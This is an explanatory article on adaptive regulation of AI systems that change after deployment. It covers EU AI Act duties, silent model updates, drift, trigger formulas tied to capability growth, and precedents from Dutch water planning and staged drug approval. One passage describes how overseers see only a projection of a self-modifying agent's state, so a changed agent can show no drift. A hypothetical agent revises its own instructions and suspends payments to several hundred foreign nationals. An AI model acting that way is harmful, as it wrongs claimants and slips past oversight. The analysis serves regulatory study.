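# Adaptive regulation and sandboxes for AI systems that change after deployment

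## What does it mean for an AI system to change after deployment?

In adaptive regulation, a regulator plans from the start to revise its rules and permissions as evidence comes in. This helps with AI systems because they keep changing after someone tests one version and clears it for use. Their makers retrain them, their users reconfigure them, and some systems alter themselves as they work.

Regulators have several ways to oversee AI systems that change after deployment. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop or test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from particular rules. Staged approval starts with narrow permission, which the regulator widens, holds or withdraws as evidence from use comes in. An adaptive pathway is a sequence of possible policy steps that a regulator sets out in advance, along with the observations that would cause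 a move from one step to another. A regulator can also authorise a maker's plan listing future changes together with the product itself.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI systems that entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the definitions. The *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider describes in the system's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Conformity assessment* is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. "High-risk" covers certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring. *Post-market monitoring* is the provider's systematic collection of evidence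 on how the system performs after release. The legislators expected change and defined an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

### Where the changes come from

Six sources of change matter for a regulator, and they differ a good deal in who is in a position to notice.

| What changes | Who causes it | Who can see it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through retraining or replacement | The provider, or the firm that supplies the provider's model | The firm that makes the change; others mostly if it tells them | Months of preparation, then a switch that can reach every user at once |
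| Settings and manner of use | The deployer | The deployer's staff, and often not the provider | Minutes |
| The world around a fixed system (drift) | Nobody who builds or runs the system | Anyone who compares outputs with correct answers, usually late | Months, or a single day when a law changes |
| What the system has learned in use | The system's operation, within a design that the provider chose | The provider, if it keeps versions and logs | Continuously |
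| An agent's memory, tools and permissions | People grant tools and permissions; the agent's work fills the memory | Whoever administers the agent, if they read the memory | Minutes for a tool, every session for memory |
| The system's own code, instructions or weights | The system | Whoever keeps and reads a record of each edit | As fast as the system runs, unless a person must approve each edit |

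Retraining means updating a trained model on newer or additional data. A provider can also replace the model under a product with a different one. It often rents that model through an API, the connection over which one firm's software calls another's, and the model's name in the API can stay the same when the model changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat", used by the AI developer DeepSeek, stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also examined nine model providers and found that seven publish numerical safety results, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety tests.

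One person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author then audited the evidence. This is a reason for caution about the rankings, but a weaker reason to doubt a score of zero out of nine, because Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples. The link is also technically feasible. The hosting firm Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so an evaluator who records the hash can check later that nothing has changed.

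An AI system's behavior can change even when its model does not. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish the model layer from a system layer and a surface layer. The system layer holds the standing instructions, the safety filters, the sources the system searches and the tools it may call. The provider and the deployer each control part of it. The surface layer is where the chatbot and API versions of a product differ. A deployer can also change how the system is used without changing any settings, for example by applying it to a new group of people. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a deployer that steers a model with prompts has more room to argue that it has not modified the system than one that trains the model further, even when the effect is the same. This gives deployers a reason to prefer prompting over further training.

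Drift is the odd one out, since the system may give exactly the answers it always gave. A model learns from past data a relation between inputs *x* and correct outputs *y*. One can write the pattern in that data as a joint probability:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P(x)*, changes, but the right answer to any given case stays the same. In concept drift, *P(y | x)* changes, so the same case now has a different right answer. Software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. Correcting concept drift typically takes fresh cases with known right answers, which are expensive. The usual remedy for either is retraining, so a change in the world tends to lead to a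 change in the model a few months later.

Some systems learn continuously during use instead of waiting to be retrained in batches. Batch retraining produces distinct versions that can each be tested. In continual learning, small updates accumulate with no natural stopping point for testing, although Afdideh and colleagues note that the boundary between the two approaches blurs when a provider retrains in small increments. Learning during use can also make copies of the same system diverge, because they see different local data, and over time they may no longer be one system. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) mention this divergence in passing in *Update Opacity*.

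An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or payment systems. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's regulatory profile depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects, not on its internal architecture. If they are right, giving an agent access to a payment system, which an administrator can do in an afternoon, can change its regulatory profile more than a new model would.

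A self-modifying system is one whose own operation changes its weights, code, instructions or stored memory in ways that alter its later behaviour. Learning in use and agent memory can both meet that definition, and research systems that rewrite their own code carry it further. *Layered Mutability* (2026) gives a compact statement of the oversight problem. It describes an agent's internal state at time *t* as *x<sub>t</sub>*, made up of five layers: the original training, the later training for acceptable behaviour, the agent's account of itself, its memory, and changes to its weights while it runs. Overseers never see *x<sub>t</sub>*. They see a projection of it,

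$$y_t = O(x_t)$$

which may contain only logs, behaviour and the layers visible at the surface. Two quite different internal states can have the same projection. An overseer who compares this month's logs with last month's may therefore measure no drift at all in an agent that has changed considerably.

### Why a single approval fits badly

Test evidence describes the version tested. If a system wrongly refuses three claims in a hundred during its trials, that error rate describes how those weights and settings handled the claims of that period. Applying it to a later version requires an argument that the two versions behave alike where it matters. The argument is easy when a provider has only corrected a spelling mistake on a button, but harder when the underlying model is new. A provider that does not know the model has changed will not attempt the argument.

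Neither forbidding changes nor requiring the full set of tests after each one works well. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to updates because a frozen system loses its fit with a changing world, which is the problem of drift again. Full retesting is practical for a product that changes once a year, but hardly for one that changes every week, and a system that learns continuously would never finish testing. The AI Act takes a middle course, under which certain unforeseen changes make the system legally new and in need of a new assessment, but a wide range of changes below that threshold is permitted.

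Approval also implicitly covers the people who work with the system. They learn over months when to trust it and where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge false without anyone noticing. "Update opacity" means that even experts cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one on the same input. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, this can happen because nobody kept the records, because the records sit in another department, or because they are too technical for a busy user to use. They think telling users about every update would not help, because users would miss the important notices among the trivial ones. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes are worth reporting, and to whom.

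### One service over one year

Suppose that the benefits agency of an EU country starts using a new AI service for housing-support claims at the beginning of 2028. The service is hypothetical but has no unusual features. A software firm, the provider, built it on a language model rented from a large AI developer. The agency is the deployer. The service reads each application and the attached payslips and letters, then recommends that a caseworker grant the claim, refuse it or ask for more evidence.

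The choice of year matters because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on AI agents in lending, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the high-risk duties now apply to credit scoring. Eligibility for public benefits is on the same list of high-risk uses.

Before the launch, the provider tests the service on several thousand old claims, carries out the conformity assessment itself, as the Act allows for this kind of use, and writes a monitoring plan. The agency must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* requires of public authorities. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (springlex, 2024) also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,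 training and authority. All of this work is based on the service as it stands in January.

In February the AI developer points the model's name at a newer release. The provider's software still calls that name, so it now uses the new model, which is stricter with documents and treats an unsigned doctor's letter as missing evidence. The developer knows about the switch, and the provider may know, since the amended Act requires it to have a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The agency notices a few more requests for evidence, and no one informs the regulator.

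In April a manager at the agency, facing a backlog, cuts the time before incomplete claims close from thirty days to fourteen. This would have done little harm with the January model, but with the February model it closes the claims of people who are waiting for a doctor to sign a letter. The agency knows about the deadline and the developer knows about the model, but neither knows about both, and again nobody tells the regulator.

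Both kinds of drift occur in the summer. Covariate shift occurs when a large employer closes in June and the agency starts to receive claims from people with irregular earnings, who were rare in the test set. Concept drift occurs on 1 July, when parliament raises the income limit and claims that the service learned to refuse should now be approved. No one has changed the software. The errors come to light through appeals, which take until the autumn.

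In September the provider switches on a function that learns from caseworkers' corrections, separately in each office. Within weeks, two offices receive different recommendations on nearly identical claims. If the provider described this function in its original assessment, the learning counts as a planned change and the provider doesn't need to do a new assessment.

In October, the provider turns the service, which previously only made recommendations, into an agent that can query bank records and suspend payments. The agent also keeps notes on past cases and uses them to revise its own working instructions. The provider can hardly claim that the service still has its January purpose, so it carries out a new assessment, and this change at least leaves a record that the regulator can find if it looks.

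Then, in November, one of the agent's revisions treats a certain type of foreign bank account as a sign of hidden income and suspends payments to several hundred foreign nationals. Under the Act, a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights is a serious incident. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the provider must generally report such an incident as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most fifteen days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died. This is the first change in the year that reaches the regulator through a routine report, and it does so only after it has caused harm.

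Monitoring should have caught some of this earlier. The European Commission's *Article 72* page, which gives the duty as it has stood since July 2026, requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The Commission's *Recital 155* page lists systems that continue to learn after release as one reason for this duty. But the data goes to the provider, and the monitoring plan is part of the provider's technical documentation. Article 72 does not require the provider to send regular results to the regulator. The agency would have had to raise the alarm if it had reason to think that the service posed a risk, but through the spring and summer it saw only a backlog and some appeals.

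The regulator now wants to know what happened, which requires tracing events back through October and September to a model switch in February. Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider of ordinary software can comply by leaving it alone. This agent rewrites its notes and instructions every working day, so the evidence will change during the investigation unless someone stops the agent and copies its state.

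## How can a regulator make rules when it cannot predict what will happen?

The provider of the housing-support service could estimate from old claims how often the service would wrongly refuse a new one. But it couldn't estimate the chance that February's model switch and April's shorter deadline would do harm together, because nobody had thought of the combination and so there was no data on it.

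The error rate is an ordinary risk, the kind that insurers price. An insurer has a list of possible outcomes, with a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and a loss *L<sub>i</sub>* for each, and can compare policies by their expected loss:

$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

RAND's introduction *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. Any one of these gaps is enough to make the formula unreliable. The list of outcomes may be incomplete, experts may dispute the probabilities, or caseworkers and claimants may disagree about whether ten late payments are worse than one wrongful suspension. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel distinguish uncertainties that can be treated with probabilities from those that cannot, and consider the second kind more important.

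Trying to forecast better may not help a regulator in this position. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) warns that under deep uncertainty, methods built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The AI Act nearly ran into this problem. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted systems by their purpose, but ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had no single purpose. Legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, and luckily they could do so before the Act passed.

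In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes propose that planners look for actions they can take now that would serve long-term interests across a wide range of futures, rather than try to predict what will happen. Often the best such action is one they can revise.

### Policies designed for revision

Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) make a general case for designing policies that can change as policymakers learn, instead of looking for the policy that is optimal for their best guess about the future. When many futures are plausible, perhaps no fixed policy will do well in all of them, but new information will probably resolve much of the uncertainty over time. RAND's *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking* (1997), a draft for aviation policymakers, had already called for monitoring, triggers that set off contingency plans, and stated limits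 to the analysis beyond which policymakers should reconsider the whole policy.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe how a planner puts such a policy together. For the benefits service, the regulator might first set an objective, such as wrongly refusing no more than three claims in a hundred. It would then choose a basic plan, such as allowing the service only to make recommendations, and protect that plan against failure. *Mitigating* actions reduce likely harms. For example, a caseworker could confirm every refusal. *Hedging* actions limit uncertain harms. For example, some offices could keep the old procedure. Planners can also take *seizing* actions to use likely opportunities and *shaping* actions to make success more likely.

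The regulator also has to know when the plan is failing. A signpost is a quantity that it monitors, such as the share of refusals that claimants overturn on appeal. A trigger is the value of the signpost, say 5%, at which the regulator must take an agreed action. It prepares its responses in advance. It may defend the plan without changing it, for example by clarifying the guidance to caseworkers, or correct it by withdrawing the service from one type of claim. If things go better than expected, it may extend the service. If an assumption behind the plan clearly no longer holds, it starts the analysis again.

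Haasnoot and colleagues think this approach leaves too much open because it doesn't specify how to find the weak points, in what order to take the actions, or when to hedge now rather than wait for a trigger. Their method adds a way to work out the order.

### The pathways method on a Dutch lake

Their worked case is the IJsselmeer, the large lake from which much of the Netherlands draws fresh water in dry periods. They first define success in terms that somebody can check. For a hundred years there should be no floods, no harm to nature, and water shortages at most once in ten years. They set this definition against scenarios in which the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the Dutch population either falls from 16 million to 12 million or rises to 24 million.

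Planners then estimate the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet the objectives, which is the step that distinguishes the method. They call this point an adaptation tipping point, and the date when a scenario reaches it the measure's "sell-by date". The date only has to be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that existing water policy would suffice for about thirty years, and rated the alternatives as follows.

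| Measure for fresh water | Sell-by date | Relative cost (0 to +++) |
|---|---|---|
| Make water levels more flexible under the current plan | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | 2070–2090 | + |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring and adapt infrastructure | after 2100 | ++ |
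| Change to crops that tolerate salt or drought | after 2100 | ++ |

Planners can use these dates to draw alternative sequences of measures on a chart that looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show which other measures the planners can switch to before then. They strike out sequences that make little sense, such as those that start with the largest works, which may never be necessary and will still be available later.

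People will prefer different routes. Someone who trusts government to control nature would manage the lake's level, someone who puts the environment and equity first would change what farmers grow, and someone who trusts markets would wait for better technology. But all of them could accept more efficient use of water in the regions as a first step, and a small rise in the lake could follow. The planners can settle the main disagreement later, when they'll know more, as long as they keep the later options open. Raising the lake substantially is unnecessary before about 2080, but will be impossible if people have built houses along the shore, so the plan needs building rules now.

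Choosing signposts is difficult. Water managers would like to use peak river flows to tell whether the climate is changing, but these vary so much from year to year that a trend takes very long to show. Sea level, population and land use change gradually, so their trends are easier to see. A trigger must also come well before the tipping point, because most measures take time to prepare. The planners also review the dates. Haasnoot and colleagues report in the same article that newer model runs suggested the existing policy might last about fifty years instead of thirty.

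The case is a much simplified illustration, and its sell-by dates rest on expert judgement and earlier studies because nobody had a suitable model of the whole delta. Even so, the Dutch Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water, included the case in its guide to "adaptive delta management" and was developing its own pathways at the time of the article. Planners for the Thames Estuary had used decision trees for a similar purpose. The Dutch experience also revealed two difficulties. Policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to say when a measure has failed, and the map becomes hard to draw when several regions with different pathways affect each other.

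It is hard to know whether the method leads to better decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an older warning that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method, and that observing one plan over time cannot prove it either without a rival plan for comparison. The Dutch will not have that comparison, because they can follow only one plan for their delta.

### Reviews written into law

Regulators have a longer record with a simpler tool, a legal requirement to reopen a rule. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) presents planned adaptive regulation as an answer to the "pacing problem", the difficulty of keeping rules up to date with science and technology. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) defines the practice as one in which the regulator commits in advance to re-evaluating an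 existing policy from scratch, and somebody makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation.

Few programmes both study the effects of their rules and revise the rules in response. McCray and colleagues collected 32 American initiatives, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found that five did both. Some of the others changed rules without learning anything about their effects, and some didn't act on what they learned. The road-safety agency, for instance, produced a series of studies on what its past rules had achieved, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. The collection came from informal enquiries, so the proportion is only a rough indication. Every American president from Carter to Clinton had also ordered or set up some kind of review of existing rules, but the results were hard to find.

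Air quality is the best developed of the five. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. In each review, EPA scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the standard. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme timed to serve the coming reviews. The first standard counted all suspended particles, which in practice meant visible smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles did more of the harm, the EPA changed what it measured as well as the limit, moving first to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5.

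The American law behind the particle reviews sets the date of a review in advance but leaves its outcome open. A Dutch pathway specifies in advance which observation will trigger action and what that action will be. A fixed date is enough if what is being regulated changes slowly.

### How early a trigger for AI must sit

If a measurable AI capability doubled every four months, it would double fifteen times during a five-year review cycle, growing more than 32,000-fold. Such a trend should not be expected to last that long, but a regulator that reviews its rules only on a fixed schedule is relying on it to end sooner.

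A trigger does better if it allows for the time a rule takes to come into force. Let *U* be the level of capability that the regulator considers unacceptable without the new rule, *L* the lead time and *d* the doubling time. The trigger *T* must sit at

$$T = U \times 2^{-L/d}$$

If the lead time is twelve months and the capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold while officials draft, consult and wait. The trigger must therefore be set at one eighth of the unacceptable level. If evaluators need another three months to test a model and publish the result, the lead time is fifteen months and the trigger must be set at less than one thirteenth of that level.

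Four months is a realistic doubling time for at least one measure of AI ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter horizon that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. The choice of estimate matters a good deal. The table assumes a twelve-month lead time and a regulator that considers a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, unacceptable without new safeguards.

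| Doubling time | Growth in twelve months | Trigger for a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | 2.3 hours |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 5 hours |
| 4.2 months | 7.2-fold | 5.5 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 5.8 hours |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 11 hours |

In METR's January table, GPT-5 stood at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, so Opus 4.5 had just passed the five-hour trigger. METR then corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered recent values by up to 20%. A full 20% would put Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, below the trigger, and a company that disliked the new rule would have had a decent case for stopping it. But by then a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, 40 hours would follow in roughly seven months, so even a rule begun that day would have arrived too late.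 Capabilities jump when a developer releases a model, while the formula assumes smooth growth, so a careful regulator would set the trigger lower than one eighth.

The regulator might also become unable to measure the signpost. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the reading for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". With an eightfold allowance, the regulator can therefore set a usable trigger only for unacceptable levels up to 128 hours, and it could not use the same tasks to confirm that a model had reached 40 hours. It needs a second signpost ready before the first stops working, and should treat the loss of a measurement as a trigger.

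A time horizon is also only an indirect measure of danger. In a benefits office, a model limited to short tasks may do a lot of damage, and being able to do longer tasks may not make it more harmful. For the housing-support service, appeals and wrongful suspensions would be better signposts, although they appear only after someone has been harmed.

### What critics say about changeable rules

Ecologists tried managing by experiment well before anyone proposed it for AI. *Appraising Adaptive Management* concludes that the approach had been more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems. It also argues that disputing parties should first agree on the questions they want answered, which in practice they had not done. This is a problem for a method meant for people who disagree about values. The Dutch answer is to start with steps that several camps can accept,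 but this works only where such steps exist.

Businesses complain most about losing legal certainty. Morgan (2014) describes presenting an industry group with a plan under which a standing committee would gather experience with carbon capture and storage from around the world, and the EPA would revisit its standard every eight years. The group was alarmed: "We need certainty, don't change things on us over time." It accepted the idea once Morgan and his colleagues explained that they intended to revise the general framework and leave existing licences unchanged unless a major risk appeared.

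This bargain is sensible for a power plant, which stays much the same for decades, but it suits an AI service less well. If the regulator promises not to change the permission it gave in January, and the provider replaces the model in February, the promise covers a service that nobody assessed. The regulator could offer stability to the assessed version alone and hold later versions to the current rules. Firms would still know in advance what would cause a rule to change and what would replace it, which is more than they know when a legislature acts after a scandal. They would not know when the change would come, and that uncertainty is hardest on small firms without lawyers to follow the signposts.

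Frequent revision also gives industry more chances to influence the rules. McCray and colleagues speculate that public-interest groups dislike reopening rules because they expect to be outmatched by firms each time. The usual protection, which all five American programmes use, is to separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. In 1975, Congress made air-safety investigators fully independent by taking them out of the transport department. It did so after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft and critics alleged that the manufacturer, the licensing authority and the White House had resisted the investigators' recommendations.

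Separation does little, though, against a firm that adapts its product to the wording of the rule. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) expects AI developers to split up or relabel systems to avoid a high-risk category without reducing the harm. He argues this without measuring how often it happens. Still, his argument is a reason to prefer signposts that record outcomes, since a firm can rename a system more easily than it can persuade claimants not to appeal.

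A related fear is that revision will mostly loosen rules, because the firms that pay to comply are better organised than the people the rules protect. The air-quality record is mildly reassuring, since McCray and colleagues found that reviews had tightened some standards and relaxed others. Fixed laws can be loosened too. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by ordinary amendment, before the duties had applied to anyone and could have produced any evidence, which a planned review would at least have required. To guard against one-sided revision, a regulator can set the conditions for relaxing and tightening a rule at the same time, and require equally good evidence for both.

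Ignored triggers are the best documented problem. The EPA repeatedly missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. In the American survey, McCray and colleagues found six promises of regular review that they could not confirm had been kept. Agencies had understandable reasons, including small budgets and the fear of looking weak if they reversed themselves. But a delay that is only an annoyance in air regulation does more harm in the AI example, where capability doubles every four months. One remedy is to give outsiders a legal right to enforce the trigger, like the one the EPA's opponents used. Another is to have the agreed restriction take effect automatically unless the regulator publishes reasons for stopping it. Neither remedy is available for the capability thresholds that AI developers set for themselves, unless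 a law or contract makes those thresholds binding.

Adaptation works least well against irreversible harm, because people must survive a mistake to learn from it. Paz points out that market dominance and established infrastructure can make a course irreversible long before its effects are clear. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Hedging and early triggers help, but it is better to require, as the pathways map does, that every route meet a minimum standard from the start. Dutch law sets flood standards for each ring of dikes, for example a 1 in 1,250 chance per year that the water reaches a critical level, and planners experiment only with options that meet them. Engineers can estimate whether a dike meets such a standard, but nobody yet has a comparable calculation for an AI model. A regulator that wants a minimum standard for irreversible harm must therefore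 set it by judgement, and will sometimes forbid things that would have turned out to be harmless.

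## What happened when medicines were approved in stages?

Drug regulators, unlike AI regulators, have a standard test of whether a product works. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides whether each patient receives the new drug or the alternative. Since 1992, though, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let some drugs onto the market before their makers finish the decisive trial. This is the longest-running test of staged approval. Europe later planned a more ambitious version, but it never reached patients.

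### Licensing a drug in steps

Under ordinary licensing, a drug goes from experimental to approved in a single step. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and his colleagues proposed that regulators instead license a drug while acknowledging uncertainty about it, then repeatedly collect data and reconsider the licence.

Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) set out the steps in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*. The maker first tests the drug in a limited group, typically patients with few other options, and the regulator licenses it only for that group. After each further round of trials and records of ordinary use, the regulator widens or narrows the group. The insurers and public bodies that pay for drugs take part from the start and also revise what they cover after each round. Doctors, who can normally prescribe a licensed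 drug to almost anyone, would have less freedom to prescribe it outside the group.

Eichler and colleagues argued for approving medicines earlier because some patients run out of time. Each disease has a period during which treatment can still help. If the number of new cases is steady, every year of delay means that one year's worth of patients miss that period, whether the disease kills in months or does its damage over decades. They would still require the expected benefits to outweigh the expected risks at every stage, but would let the regulator be less sure of both at first. They expected patients to come to less harm overall than under the existing system, because monitoring would continue after the licence. The EMA set out to see whether the idea was practical.

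### What the European pilot produced

The EMA opened its pilot in March 2014 to drugs already in development. The pilot created no new kind of licence and, according to EMA's *Adaptive pathways*, relied on existing tools such as conditional marketing authorisation, which the EU has used since 2006 to license some drugs on incomplete data.

According to *EMA to Continue Adaptive Pathways Program as Pilot Ends* (Brennan, 2016), a company applying to the pilot needed a plan to widen the drug's licence, or strengthen the evidence behind it, in steps. It also had to involve the bodies that judge whether a drug is worth paying for, and to supplement randomised trials with "real-world data", meaning observations from ordinary care. Companies sent in 62 applications. The EMA invited 20 to a short first meeting and 18 to a longer one with other interested parties, and seven went on to formal advice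 about their studies. Patient representatives attended four of the 18 longer meetings. The EMA told most applicants to use the traditional route.

The EMA's *Final report on the adaptive pathways pilot* (August 2016) concluded that regulators, doctors, patients and the bodies that assess a drug's value could agree in advance on a plan for collecting evidence. The agency then moved the scheme into its regular advice service. But critics drew much of their material from the same report. In its response, *Adaptive pathways* (2016), the German institute IQWiG, which assesses treatments, quoted the report's finding that most plans were "vague" about the purpose of the real-world data, and complained that the EMA had no better method to suggest. Three groups of critics, in a joint statement published by the French drug bulletin Prescrire (2016), pointed to proposals that stalled when closer advice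 cast doubt on whether the studies were feasible or sound. The public could not check the details, since the EMA treated them as commercially sensitive.

The pilot ended before any of its drugs was licensed, so it provides no evidence on whether patients would have done better under staged approval. It did test whether companies could write a convincing plan for staged approval, and most could not.

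Davis, Lexchin and colleagues (2016), in *"Adaptive pathways" to drug authorisation*, doubted the plan to approve drugs on mid-stage evidence and study them further in use. Nearly half of the drugs that succeed in mid-stage trials fail in the large final ones, so they gave a drug approved at that stage about an even chance of success. This may be too pessimistic about the drugs the scheme was meant for, because Eichler and colleagues wanted signs such as exceptional response rates before an early licence. The objection that real-world data may not settle whether a drug is safe is harder to answer. The diabetes drug pioglitazone came onto the European market in 2000, and early evidence suggested that it might cause bladder cancer. Researchers still disagreed about this after more than a dozen observational studies.

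Davis and colleagues also doubted that the later trials would arrive on time. The EMA had replied to such worries with a 2011 study that found companies' compliance "generally very good". In more recent evaluations of conditionally approved drugs, the median wait for the confirmatory study was four years, and there were substantial delays in half of the cases. The tuberculosis drug bedaquiline received its licence in 2014 despite trial data pointing to a fivefold higher risk of death, and the maker had until 2022 to report on the drug's long-term effect on deaths.

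### The American route, step by step

The American procedure starts with a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. In cancer this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, which doctors can observe long before they know whether the drug helps patients live longer. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on the surrogate is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The maker can then sell the drug, but must run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial verifies the benefit, and can withdraw the approval if it doesn't.

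In June 2020, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug, for patients whose cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial failed to show that patients on the drug lived longer, and the FDA withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The drug is still on sale because the withdrawal left its separate approval for maintenance treatment in place. A regulator can withdraw approval for one use of a product without banning the product.

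Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the company Biogen, shows how much staged approval depends on the choice of surrogate. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail, but a later analysis found a benefit in one of them. The FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against relying on that trial. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain whose connection with memory loss was in dispute. It gave Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the federal insurer for older Americans, limited the drug's use where the FDA had not, deciding in 2022 to pay for it only within clinical trials, and few patients received it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up the drug and ending the confirmatory trial, which left unanswered whether aducanumab helped patients.

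### How often the benefit was real

In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier research on accelerated approval and add a study of Medicare patients. *The therapeutic futility paradox* cites a separate study of 46 uses of cancer drugs. The results look inconsistent because the studies count different things.

| Approvals studied | What the researchers counted | Result |
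|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals for all diseases, 1992–2020 | Uses without a completed confirmatory trial | Nearly half |
| Cancer uses whose benefit the FDA accepted as verified, 1992–2017 | Uses in which patients lived longer | 20% |
| 46 cancer uses with more than five years of follow-up | Uses with clinical benefit in later trials | 43% |
| Cancer uses approved 2013–2023 | Uses withdrawn for lack of evidence of benefit | 22% |
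| 90 cancer uses approved 2012–2020 | Medicare patients on drugs that lengthened survival | 45% |

The "nearly half" includes drugs that were new when the researchers counted, and a drug whose trial is unfinished may still work. Conversion to regular approval, however, is a generous measure of success. Of the roughly 179,000 patients in Naci and colleagues' study, 80% took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to regular approval, but only 45% took one that had been shown to lengthen life. At least a third of all the patients therefore took a drug that the FDA converted without proof that it lengthened life. This is partly because the confirmatory trial also relied on a surrogate in more than half of accelerated approvals. A cancer drug can, however, benefit patients in ways other than longer survival.

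Naci and colleagues estimate that patients gained about 76,000 years of life from early access, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. About 30,000 patients took drugs for uses that the FDA or the makers later withdrew. These numbers are estimates because Medicare does not publish what each drug was used for, so Naci and colleagues extrapolated from one commercial insurer's claims. When a prescription could have been for several uses, they assumed one with a survival benefit, which favours the drugs.

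Withdrawing a drug can take years after its confirmatory trial fails. The FDA gave Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019, its confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal the next year, but the maker contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. In Europe, *The Iterative Development of Medicines* (Nicotera, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2019) counts 30 conditional authorisations in about ten years, none of which the regulator revoked or suspended. The paper presents this as a sign that the system works, but it could equally mean that the regulator is reluctant to revoke authorisations. If each drug had a 10% chance of deserving revocation, the chance that none of the thirty deserved it would be 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. However, many of the thirty were recent, and their final evidence had yet to arrive.

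### Why the last study is late

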